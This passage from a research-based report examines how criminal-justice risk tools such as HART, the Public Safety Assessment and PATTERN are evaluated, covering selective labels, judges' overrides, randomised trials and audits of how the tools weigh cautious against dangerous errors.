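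When judges override the tool and release someone, they supply one of the missing outcomes, but the people they release are not a fair sample. If judges release only the members of group A who have a relative in the courtroom, those people may do better than the rest of the group would have, and the next version of the tool may underestimate the risk of the rest.

Statisticians often correct for an unbalanced sample by giving extra weight to the few released people who resemble those held. This correction fails when no such people were released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants may be ineligible for release if police arrest them for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order.

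The problem is less severe in diversion. Most suspects whom Checkpoint would have refused were not facing two years in custody, so Urwin could follow them and fill in every cell of HART's error table. But a suspect who spent most of those two years in prison had little chance to commit a robbery in Durham. Unless the force allowed for that, some of the suspects counted as HART's cautious errors had no opportunity to offend.

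### An arrest is not an offence

Urwin examined nine cases from the 2013 test, three from each of three groups, to see what HART's errors looked like. She picked two cases in each group at random and chose the third herself.

| HART's forecast | What the test counted | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Arrest for rape | No further action |
| Low | Arrest for arson with intent to endanger life and grievous bodily harm | Charged, found not guilty |
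| Low | Arrest for sexual offences against a child | No further action |
| High | No offence | A caution for criminal damage, which the data missed |
| High | No offence | Signs that domestic abuse might be continuing |
| High | No offence | No later arrest found |
| High | Arrest for robbery | No further action |
| High | Arrest for robbery | No further action |
| High | Arrest for murder | Convicted |

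None of the three dangerous errors ended in a conviction for the serious offence, so a test that counted only convictions would not have classed them as dangerous errors. It would also have classed two of the three correct high forecasts as cautious errors. The same tool can therefore look too lenient when the test counts arrests and too harsh when it counts convictions.

Convictions aren't a better measure of what people did, because many rapes and robberies never end in conviction. The first man in the table had 454 of the 509 votes for low risk, and police arrested him for rape 87 days after the forecast. A court later convicted him of a domestic assault, so the low forecast was wrong even if he was innocent of the rape.

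The fourth case has the opposite fault. The man came to the police station voluntarily and accepted a caution, but the test counted only arrests. Urwin concluded that he should have been in the moderate group.

Arrests affect the forecast as well as the outcome. The fifth man's record listed one "murder" offence, a category that covers both murder and attempted murder, because police had once arrested him on suspicion of attempted murder. They took no further action, but HART still used the offence as a predictor. Nine cases are far too few to estimate how often any of this happened.

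### When the programme changes the outcome

Suppose 100 people with moderate forecasts go through Checkpoint. Under the ordinary process 45 would have reoffended, but after the programme only 35 do. A moderate forecast predicts a new, minor offence, so an analyst checking the tool will count the forecasts for at least the 65 people who did not reoffend as wrong. Fifty-five of those forecasts would have been wrong anyway. The other ten would have been right without the programme, and its managers will reasonably claim them as successes.

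Nobody can tell which ten they were. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same point about bail, where we can't determine, without further assumptions, what a particular detained person would have done if released. Many arguments for and against cash bail depend on what detained people would have done.

If Durham had rebuilt HART using data on people who had been through Checkpoint, the model would have underestimated the risk that people with similar records pose without the programme's help. It would then have forecast some similar suspects as low risk, and the original rule would have kept them out of the programme that had helped others like them.

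Harsh treatment can distort the record too, if it leads to crimes or arrests that make a high forecast look correct.

Checkpoint probably had little effect on HART's measured accuracy. The 53.8 per cent figure comes from months when the trial was running, but only about 260 people got places in the whole trial, and a ten-point effect on them amounts to about 26 people. By comparison, Urwin collected 888 forecasts in seven weeks in the autumn of 2016.

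### Similar cases, different judges

The detention studies compared strict and lenient judges, and this method can also reveal cautious errors. Suppose the judge in the first table has a more lenient colleague who sees similar defendants.

| | Cases | Released | Missed court | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 700 | 70 | 300 |
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 130 | 100 |

The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 60 more absentees. If she released everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 200 others, 30 per cent of those 200 missed court and 140 came back. The strict judge would have held those 140 needlessly. The comparison therefore gives the number of cautious errors, but not which people were affected.

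This comparison works only if the two judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only over where to put the cut-off. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, note that statistical tests often reject it, and that records from panels where several judges rule on the same case often contradict it too. If the judges are like the Philadelphia magistrate who was lenient on shoplifting but strict on robbery, the extra 200 releases are the net difference between two different mixes of people, and the 30 per cent may not describe any real group.

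The method also assumes that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or holding people. That assumption fails if a judge who releases more defendants also imposes more fees or conditions. The method provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge held.

### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

Researchers can drop the assumption about ranking if they accept a range instead of one figure. If the courthouse released all 1,000 people, at least 130 would miss court, because that many of the people the lenient judge released did. At most 230 would miss it, if all 100 people she held would also have done so.

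The strict judge's defendants are similar, so the same limits apply to them. She saw 70 absentees among the people she released, so between 60 and 160 of the 300 she held would have missed court. The other 140 to 240 were cautious errors. Without the limits, that number could have been anywhere from 0 to 300. With them, she can tell that she made at least twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. With real data, the limits would need a margin for chance.

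Adding monotonicity wouldn't narrow this range. Kolesár and colleagues prove that this is generally true when one of the two outcomes is known in advance, as it is here because nobody in jail can fail to come to court.

A more modest policy is harder to evaluate. If the chief judge orders the strict judge to release 200 more people, the number who miss court could be anywhere from 0 to 160, depending on whom the strict judge chooses. She might pick the safest people or people no other judge would have released. To narrow the range, researchers have to assume a limit on how much judges can disagree, and Kolesár and colleagues take their limit from the panels.

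Judges also know things that the data leave out, such as whether a defendant's mother has promised to drive him to court. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) presents a method that assumes an unrecorded fact influences both the judge's decision and the outcome. Researchers can then vary the strength of that influence and see how much their estimates change.

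*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only ranges when judges have such knowledge. It gives exact answers only if, among people with the same record, release was effectively random and every kind of defendant had some chance of release. New Hampshire's rules do not meet the second condition.

### Drawing lots

A lottery avoids most of these assumptions. No court would jail people at random, but a diversion scheme could randomly admit one in ten of the people just above its cut-off. After admitting 100, it could estimate their reoffending rate to within about ten percentage points. Durham's lottery couldn't provide this estimate because it included only people with moderate forecasts.

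Giving places by chance would lead to some extra dangerous errors, and officials would have to tell a victim that the offender got a place that way. That may be acceptable for shoplifting, but it is much harder to defend for serious violence, which is also so rare that 100 people would be too few to measure it.

At bail hearings, researchers have instead randomised whether judges see the risk score. *Triage Score* (2026) uses such a trial to assess and improve the Public Safety Assessment, and a related trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. These trials can measure the effect of showing judges a score. But judges still choose whom to release, so the trials don't show what detained people would have done if released, and estimating how a different rule would perform requires further assumptions.

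Even "release" can be misleading. *Triage Score* uses the word to mean a decision not to require cash bail, but some of those defendants stayed in jail because of another case. If researchers don't separate them, people who had no chance to offend can look like safe releases.

### What the New York data showed

The best-known attempt to overcome the problem is by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used about 758,000 New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013, and trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court. In simulations, the model could cut missed court appearances, which the main results call "crime", by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed appearances.

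One way they handled the missing outcomes was to let the model only tighten decisions that lenient judges had already made. In the example above, the model would jail the 200 it rated riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released. Because all 900 were in fact released, researchers know whether each one missed court. If only 40 of the remaining 700 did, the model did better than the strict judge, who also released 700 defendants, 70 of whom missed court.

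The comparison with lenient judges can't test a rule that releases people whom judges held, which is how a tool would cut the jail population. For the simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues used released people with similar records as stand-ins. They still found gains when they assumed that the detained people were riskier than their records suggested. Because the two headline figures rely on these stand-ins, they are less certain than the comparison with lenient judges. They also assume that judges would follow the model exactly.

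Rambachan (2024) developed a test that doesn't need stand-ins in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. Suppose a judge released one group, 40 per cent of whom missed court, and jailed members of another. Her more lenient colleagues' results suggest that at most 25 per cent of those she jailed would have missed court. She accepted a higher risk than the one she refused, so no single cost ratio can explain both decisions.

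In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases. At least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. When the outcome also included new arrests, the figure was at least 64 per cent. These are minimums because the test allows for any information that judges had but the data lack.

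The judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The largest mistakes all concerned defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and the test found none in the middle. This fits the 2018 study, in which judges released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent.

The test assumes that judges weigh the errors differently only for a few recorded reasons, such as age, race or the seriousness of the charge. If a judge releases a mother because her children need her, and the children also make her more likely to miss court, the test could wrongly classify the judge's mercy as a bad forecast.

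Rambachan and Ludwig also replaced the judges who made mistakes with a statistical rule. The rule did better than the judges at most of the weightings they tried, but not when they set the cost of a needless detention between 0.3 and 0.8. If the two costs add up to one, as they probably do, the range runs from treating a missed court date as 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention to treating it as a quarter as bad. Many people's views would fall inside that range. So the later work confirms that a tool could correct some judges' mistakes, but it doesn't support replacing those judges under every weighting. All these data predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

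Kolesár and colleagues found that if New York released everyone, the additional people released would break the rules more often than those judges already release. Judges were therefore picking out riskier people on average, even if some did it badly. The researchers also considered a quota requiring most judges to match the release rate of the most lenient tenth. The data alone put no limits on how the additional people released under the quota would behave, but the data gave a useful range when combined with the assumption that judges disagree about as often as those on the panels did.

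They also reanalysed the Boston-area study in which dropping minor cases roughly halved new complaints, and found that several of the courts there fail the test for monotonicity. Even so, sending all the cases to the most lenient prosecutors would probably reduce crime. Requiring the other prosecutors to drop as many cases might not, because they could choose different ones to drop.

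## Do police officers and judges follow the advice?

The New York simulations assumed that judges would follow a model's recommendations exactly. Real officers and judges often don't, which changes the balance of errors that the designers chose. Officials who mostly reject harsh advice will make cautious errors less often, and dangerous errors more often, than the designers planned, and those who mostly reject lenient advice will do the reverse.

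### Durham's officers against HART

In autumn 2016, Durham asked its custody officers to forecast whether each adult suspect was high, moderate or low risk. HART made a forecast for the same suspects, but the officers didn't see it. Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts. These counts are converted from the percentages she reports.

| HART's forecast | Officer said high | Officer said moderate | Officer said low | Total |
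|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 |
| Moderate | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 |
| Low | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 |
| Total | 57 | 564 | 267 | 888 |

The officer and HART gave the same label in 499 cases, or 56 per cent. If both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed about 45 per cent of the time, because both used "moderate" for more than half of the suspects.

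HART and the officers disagreed most about who was high risk. HART gave that rating to 15 per cent of suspects and the officers gave it to 6 per cent, and they both gave it to the same person only 14 times. Urwin suspects that unsure officers chose the middle rating because a wrong "low" could mean a new victim and a wrong "high" could be serious for the suspect. The figures support this more clearly for "high" than for "low", which officers used slightly more often than HART did. But 40 per cent of the arrests in 2013 led to no new offence, so if 2016 was similar, the officers used "low" sparingly too.

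The officers' forecasts would have undone much of HART's deliberate caution. HART rated 503 of these suspects "moderate", as Checkpoint required, and the officers rated 564 "moderate", but only 354 people got that rating from both. The officers would have let in 102 people whom HART rated too dangerous and 108 whom it rated too safe, and turned away 149 whom it rated "moderate".

The sample left out children, and it is missing other cases because officers often skipped the forecast, particularly in the early weeks. Urwin notes that officers may have avoided forecasting for certain types of suspect, perhaps the ones they found hardest to judge.

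Barnes later checked both sets of forecasts, for arrests up to October 2017, against what happened over the next two years. According to Thompson, who reported the preliminary results, the officers were right 52.2 per cent of the time and HART 53.8 per cent. He also writes that HART rated as high risk 89.8 per cent of the people who came back into custody for a serious offence, compared with 81.2 per cent for officers.

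That claim can't be right as worded. In Urwin's sample the officers called only 6 per cent of suspects high risk. If about 12 per cent went on to commit a serious offence, as in 2013, the officers could have identified at most about half of them, even if every high-risk forecast was correct. The two figures are most likely the shares of serious offenders whom HART and the officers did not call low risk. HART scored 94 per cent on that measure in 2013, so 89.8 per cent would be a plausible later figure. The full study could settle the question, but Barnes had not yet published it when Thompson wrote in January 2022.

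HART and the officers were almost equally accurate overall, but if this reading is correct, HART made the error that Durham most wanted to avoid much less often. It called about 10 per cent of serious offenders low risk, compared with about 19 per cent for the officers. Thompson's other comparison also favours HART, since 78.8 per cent of its low-risk forecasts were right, against 66.5 per cent of the officers'. Barnes argued that HART applied the same rules to everyone, whereas each officer develops their own.

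### Kentucky's judges go back to old habits

Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The Intercept (2020) reported that in the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. Some of the people released this way would probably have paid bail and gone home anyway, which would explain why total releases rose by much less.

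More people also missed court or committed crimes before trial. So the law shifted the balance of errors towards leniency, as its supporters presumably intended, and this harmed some defendants and victims.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the 13-point rise had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Criminal Legal News reports that later changes to the law gave judges more room to ignore the recommendations, and that nobody oversaw when or why they did so.

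Kentucky's judges already had the risk forecasts before the law took effect. The law changed the official recommendation attached to the forecasts, and the judges' decisions changed with it. The same forecast can therefore lead to different decisions depending on the state's advice. A recommendation to release may also protect a judge from some of the blame if the case goes wrong, because the judge can point to the official advice.

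Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the recommended release of moderate-risk defendants if they were Black. Judges took "moderate" to mean fairly safe when the defendant was White but as a warning when the defendant was Black. The article credits Stevenson with the study, but it appears to be Alex Albright's work on the same law. If the finding is right, defendants with the same risk label had different chances of release, and an audit of the scores alone would have missed the difference.

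### Virginia's judges and young offenders

*Roadblock to Reform* (2018), a report by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society, compared Kentucky with Virginia, where they looked at the sentencing worksheet. In both states the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but incarceration rates hardly changed. Judges also differed widely in how willing they were to release low-risk people.

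The report's explanation is political. Kentucky elects its judges and Virginia's legislature appoints them, and the American Constitution Society says both systems reward judges for looking tough on crime. That is a good reason to expect judges to be cautious, but it doesn't explain why Kentucky's judges followed the advice at first and stopped later, since the political pressure was there from the start.

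In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Stevenson and Doleac looked more closely at Virginia. They found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges departed from the tool most consistently when the defendant was young. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think young people are less to blame. They kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores, which is partly why the tool did not reduce reoffending.

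Such a departure may be mercy rather than a bad forecast, as when a judge releases a mother for her children's sake. The designers of Virginia's tool left blame out of the score, but the judges still considered it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done under the old rules. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each new case in sequence, and staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every eligible defendant. They printed the scores and the recommendation for the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

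The choice was mainly between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before going home. The county's grid recommended a signature bond when the scores for missed court and for new crime were both below five. It recommended cash bail for higher scores, for anyone with the violence flag, and for certain serious charges.

A hearing described in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* shows how the advice could affect a judgment. The defendant, Armstrong, was accused of throwing a woman to the floor and punching her, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The court official called it a close call and followed the assessment, which favoured the signature bond.

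Such cases were too few to change the totals. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first year. The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without the scores and also 705 in the 948 cases with them. They found some evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men at higher risk of violence, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. This evidence is weak because only 400 of the defendants were women. They found no clear effect on racial differences.

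The final report covered the whole trial, and the summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, describes modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the official saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the official didn't. Low cash bail accounted for most of the difference. About the same share of defendants committed a new offence before their case ended (28 per cent in cases with the scores, 27 per cent in cases without), and there was no significant change in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

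The county expanded its use of the assessment without waiting for these results. Clark-Bernhardt's 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. Officials remain free to ignore the assessment, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

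### Counting errors that nobody saw

The trial did not remove the problem of selective labels, but random assignment lets researchers measure the *change* in cautious errors without counting the errors themselves, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues argue in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

A defendant counts as harmless here if they would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Since chance decided which cases came with scores, the share of harmless defendants should be the same with and without scores. Every harmless defendant got either a signature bond, which is the right decision, or cash bail, which is a cautious error. So if the share of harmless defendants given signature bonds is one point higher with scores, the share wrongly given cash bail must be one point lower.

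Imai and colleagues' counts for new offences show how it works.

| | Without the scores | With the scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 | |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | up 0.7 points |
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | down 1.1 points |

Cautious errors fell by about 0.7 points and dangerous errors by 1.1 points, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the defendants' records, found no significant improvement for new offences, violence or missed court dates.

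They could also estimate how well the tool would have done alone, although it decided no case in the trial by itself. The judge, working without the scores, disagreed with the tool's recommendation in 284 of the 943 cases. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, so the outcome is hidden.

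Following the tool's advice in every case would move the 195 people onto cash bail and the 89 people off it. This would add one cautious error for each harmless person among the 195 and remove one for each harmless person among the 89. Even if all 89 were harmless, the tool would make more cautious errors than the judge as long as at least 90 of the 195 were harmless. That is very likely, since 70 per cent of everyone with a signature bond stayed out of trouble.

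Dangerous errors are harder to compare, because the tool would avoid those among the 195 but might make up to 89 new ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same result in their full analysis, which used both halves of the trial to narrow the possibilities. They found that the tool alone would have made clearly more cautious errors than the judge, particularly for non-White defendants, but they found no significant difference in dangerous errors.

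### Which is better depends on the cost ratio

A judge who makes fewer cautious errors and possibly more dangerous ones is better under some weightings of the two errors and may be worse under others. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested every weighting from 100 to 1 in the defendant's favour to 100 to 1 in the public's favour.

For new violent offences, the judge alone was clearly better than the tool alone if one missed violent offence is no more than about 2.9 times as bad as one needless demand for cash bail. For missed court dates, the limit was about 0.6 times. Above these limits, the data were not enough to tell which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio.

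The paper's main finding, that the tool's decisions are less accurate than the judge's, therefore holds for people who weigh the two errors about equally. Someone who applies the Philadelphia probation department's ten-to-one ratio to violence before trial can't tell from this study whether to prefer the judge or the tool. That person might well accept the tool's additional cautious errors if it prevented enough violence, but the study was too small to show whether it would.

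Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of cases in which the scores helped. They concluded that the county should show the judge the scores only when those for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even then, the gain was only about one fewer wrong decision in every 100 cases.

They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, asking it to act as a Dane County judge. It too demanded cash bail from many more harmless people than the real judge did. They told it to weigh the risk of needless jail against the risks of crime and missed court but gave no ratio, so the model's training in effect supplied one. Newer models might do better, but without a stated ratio their training would still in effect supply it.

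These results seem to conflict with the New York research, in which a model could have improved on the judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, compares the two. The New York model was a machine-learning system with far more detail to work from than nine facts and a points table, and its gains were simulated. The review also notes that, in the New York research, a model that only learned to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges themselves, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently.

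### When bail makes little difference

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses, for why better-informed decisions changed nothing in Dane County. The first is that the scores did not separate people well there. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores.

The second is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. Imai and colleagues initially estimated that, whatever the judge decided, 67 per cent of defendants would return to court and 20 per cent would not, leaving 13 per cent for whom bail could matter. Griffin and colleagues estimated that bail would deter only about five per cent of people from misconduct.

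Because bail prevents only some new offences, the cut-off for demanding it should be much higher. If roughly 29 in every 100 defendants would commit a new offence on a signature bond, and bail would stop five of those 29, it prevents about a sixth of the harm. With a cost ratio of 10, the formula for refusals that prevent only part of the harm then raises the cut-off from 9 per cent to about 37 per cent. Hardly any defendants would reach that level unless the scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants much better than they did.

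*Triage Score*, which has several of the same researchers, proposes that tools should forecast this directly. An ordinary risk score estimates what a person would do if released. A triage score would also estimate what they would do on bail, to distinguish people whom bail would stop from offending, those who would offend either way, and those whom it might push into offending. The aim is sensible, but nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so these estimates would rest on more assumptions than an ordinary score does.

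### Looking for a safer version of the tool

The trial data could also help improve the tool. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) tried to find better rules for the violence flag and the grid.

The difficulty is that the tool always follows the same rules. A defendant gets two points for a current violent charge (three if aged 20 or under), one for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction, and one or two for earlier violent convictions. The tool flags anyone with four or more points. It has never flagged anyone with three, so there is no record of how judges treat such people when they are flagged.

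The method starts with every pattern of outcomes that fits the data and a few assumptions about how risk changes with the points. It evaluates each possible new rule under the pattern that is worst for that rule, and replaces the old rule only if the new one still does at least as well.

When the analysis gave violence a fairly low weight, the method found that the county could safely flag fewer people, but it kept the existing flagging rule when the weight was high. It also kept the existing grid, because the data were too noisy to justify a change.

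"Safe" here means unlikely to be worse than the current rule. That is a reasonable standard for a county that doesn't want to experiment with public safety, but it favors the current rule whenever the evidence is uncertain. If the designers had set the flag at three points, the method might well have supported that rule instead.

### One judge, one year

Most of these papers analyse the decisions of a single judge, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reuses the Dane County records to simulate cases divided among several judges, and tests how much the measured effect depends on who gets the scores. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts might begin to think like the tool in cases that have no printout, which would make the scores seem to have less influence than they do. Imai and colleagues checked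 whether the judge's handling of one case affected the next and did not find a problem.

Most of the papers also use only each person's first arrest. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains the problem with using later ones. People enter the trial a second time only if they are arrested again, which may depend on the judge's first decision. So the two groups, which random assignment made alike at the start, may no longer be alike by the second arrest.

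### Harsh and lenient overrides

A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in four Utah counties, showed almost the opposite pattern in how judges treat its advice. *Triage Score* analyses 9,855 first arrests there. The table compares the two trials, with Utah's figures calculated from the shares of all cases.

| | Tool recommended release, judge demanded bail | Tool recommended stricter terms, judge released |
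|---|---|---|
| Dane County, without the scores | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, with the scores | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, without the scores | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, with the scores | 72% | 16% |

("Release" means a signature bond or its Utah equivalent.)

The tool recommended something stricter than simple release for about a third of defendants in both places. The Dane County judge demanded bail from a quarter of defendants, and the Utah judges, without the scores, from about four fifths. Showing judges the scores raised their agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in each trial. The scores therefore made the Utah judges more lenient overall, but had almost no effect on overall leniency in Dane County.

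The cut-off formula gives a rough idea of how differently these judges weighed the errors. In Dane County, 30 per cent of the people who got signature bonds committed a new offence, which implies that the judge treated a new offence as less than about 2.3 times as bad as needless bail. In Utah, about 17 per cent of the people on bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, which implies a ratio of at least 5. The comparison is loose, because the follow-up periods differ, some of the Utah defendants were in jail and couldn't offend, and bail may prevent very little. But adopting the assessment clearly doesn't commit a county to one way of weighing the errors.

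The way Utah makes these decisions may explain some of the harshness. There is no live hearing. A judge reads the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history found in an online search, then decides without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. In Dane County, a defence lawyer could tell the judge that the defendant had a job or a family nearby.

The Utah judges' overrides were related to who was later arrested or cited. When judges demanded bail from people whom the tool would have released, 14 per cent had a new arrest or citation, compared with 10 per cent of those whom both judge and tool would release. When judges released people against the tool's advice, 17 per cent did, compared with 23 per cent of those whom both would treat more strictly. Judges may therefore have noticed something useful in the files, but they could have produced the same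 pattern by following the tool's scores and using a different cutoff. Of the people from whom judges demanded bail against the tool's advice, 86 per cent had no new arrest or citation.

The best evidence on whether overrides help comes from Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang's 2023 study of bail decisions. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

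Banning overrides would prevent some judges' mistakes, but it would also lose the knowledge of the good judges. Kentucky allowed overrides freely, which mostly lets in the mistakes. Concern for their own standing may also keep judges from treating the scores simply as information. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, starts from the observation that a score that misrepresents a person's risk can damage the authority of the official who relied on it. A judge with that worry has a reason to depart from a score that looks wrong, but also to ignore an accurate one that would be hard to defend in public.

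## How are the tools audited and regulated?

Officials who override a tool change how its designers weighted errors. A coding mistake, a moved cut-off or data that is a few years old can also change the weighting. Outsiders can detect these changes only if somebody publishes the right figures, and laws on risk tools seldom require the most useful one, the cost ratio between false positives and false negatives.

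### What an audit has to show

To check a weighting, an outsider would need:

- the intended cost ratio, who approved it and why
- the cut-off, as a probability as well as a score
- the full table of forecasts against outcomes, in counts, for each sex, each ethnic group and any other group that matters locally
- the same table for later years, since accuracy can fall as quickly as HART's did
- the number of overrides in each direction, and what the people concerned did next
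- an estimate for the people nobody released, given as a range with its assumptions

With the first three, anyone can compare the reoffending rates just above and just below the cut-off with the designers' stated target of 1/(1 + k). An auditor also has to check that the software in use matches the tool that researchers tested. American and Dutch auditors both found software that did not.

### PATTERN and its annual reviews

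PATTERN, the US federal prison tool, comes closest to meeting this list, because the First Step Act requires the Attorney General to review it every year and publish the result. It has four points tables, covering any reoffending and violent reoffending for men and women separately. Each prisoner gets a risk category from two of the tables, and staff use the higher one, according to score sheets published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. A man counts as low risk with up to 39 points on the table for any reoffending and up to 24 on the violent one.

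A 25-year-old man with a violent conviction, an untreated drug problem, no school diploma and no earlier record scores 40 and 27, which makes him medium risk on both. If he earns the diploma and finishes one prison programme, his scores fall to 35 and 24, and he becomes low risk.

Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15 days and can ordinarily use their credits. By early April 2022, more than 6,100 people had moved to supervised release through these credits, and another 3,155 had moved to halfway houses or home confinement, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute.

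The first review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), found wrong point values in three places and a wrong cut-off in a fourth. The women's violence table, for example, gave up to 20 points for criminal history instead of 10, and 20 points were enough to classify someone as medium risk. The developers had also counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison factories as a separate programme.

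The reviewers rebuilt the tool with corrected data and compared the two versions on everyone then in federal prison. The new version moved 2,893 people from above the line between low and medium risk to below it, and 2,585 people the other way. The old version's errors went in both directions in similar numbers, so an overall accuracy figure would hardly have shown them.

The Justice Department announced that it would reassess 14,170 people, then cut the number to 1,745 because it had decided to fix only the published scoring mistakes for the time being. It adopted a rebuilt version of the tool in April 2022. The department said no one had lost credits because of the mistakes, since the pandemic had halted most programmes. But staff were also using the risk score to help choose people for home confinement during the pandemic, so the mistakes may have kept some people from being chosen.

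### What PATTERN's cut-offs imply

The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The tool, PATTERN, came into use a few months later, so their scores were calculated retrospectively and couldn't have affected their release. The calculations below use the counts published in the report. An error here means that someone was rated medium risk or above but was not arrested or returned to federal prison within three years, or was rated low risk or below but was.

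| | Men, any reoffending | Men, violent reoffending | Women, any reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious errors | 5,393 | 10,849 | 381 |
| Dangerous errors | 4,963 | 1,486 | 1,031 |
| Cautious errors per dangerous error | 1.1 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Low-risk people who reoffended | 31% | 10% | 34% |
| Medium-risk people who reoffended | 59% | 21% | 56% |
| Cost ratio implied at the cut-off | 0.7 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 8.7 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

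The last row assumes that the risk at the cut-off lies between the averages of the groups on either side of it. On that assumption, the cut-offs in the general tables imply that a missed reoffender is roughly as bad as a needless refusal, for both men and women. But the women's table produces nearly three missed reoffenders for every needless refusal, while the men's produces about equal numbers, because fewer women have high scores. Inferring the weighting from the error counts would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the designers were more lenient towards women.

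The implied ratios are probably too low. Withholding credits keeps a person in prison for some extra weeks or months, so it prevents only the offences that would have happened in that time. If it prevents a fifth of the offences counted in the men's general table, the ratio implied by that table rises to between about 3 and 11. Only 57 per cent of the men were legally eligible for credits, so many of the errors in the table would not have changed a release date.

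Nobody seems to have considered how bad each error is when setting the cut-offs. When the reviewers rebuilt the tool, they chose new cut-offs to reproduce, as closely as possible, the sizes and reoffending rates of the old categories. In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cut-offs on the general tables, which reduced the tool's racial impact, but the department left its assessment of violent reoffending unchanged, according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*. The public knows who approved the weighting, when, and where the cut-offs now are, which is more than Durham ever published. It still doesn't know how many needless refusals the department would accept to prevent one crime.

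### Racial differences in PATTERN

These are the results for men on the general table. "Higher" means medium or high.

| | Reoffended within three years | Non-reoffenders with a higher label | Reoffenders with a lower label | Higher labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% |
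| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% |

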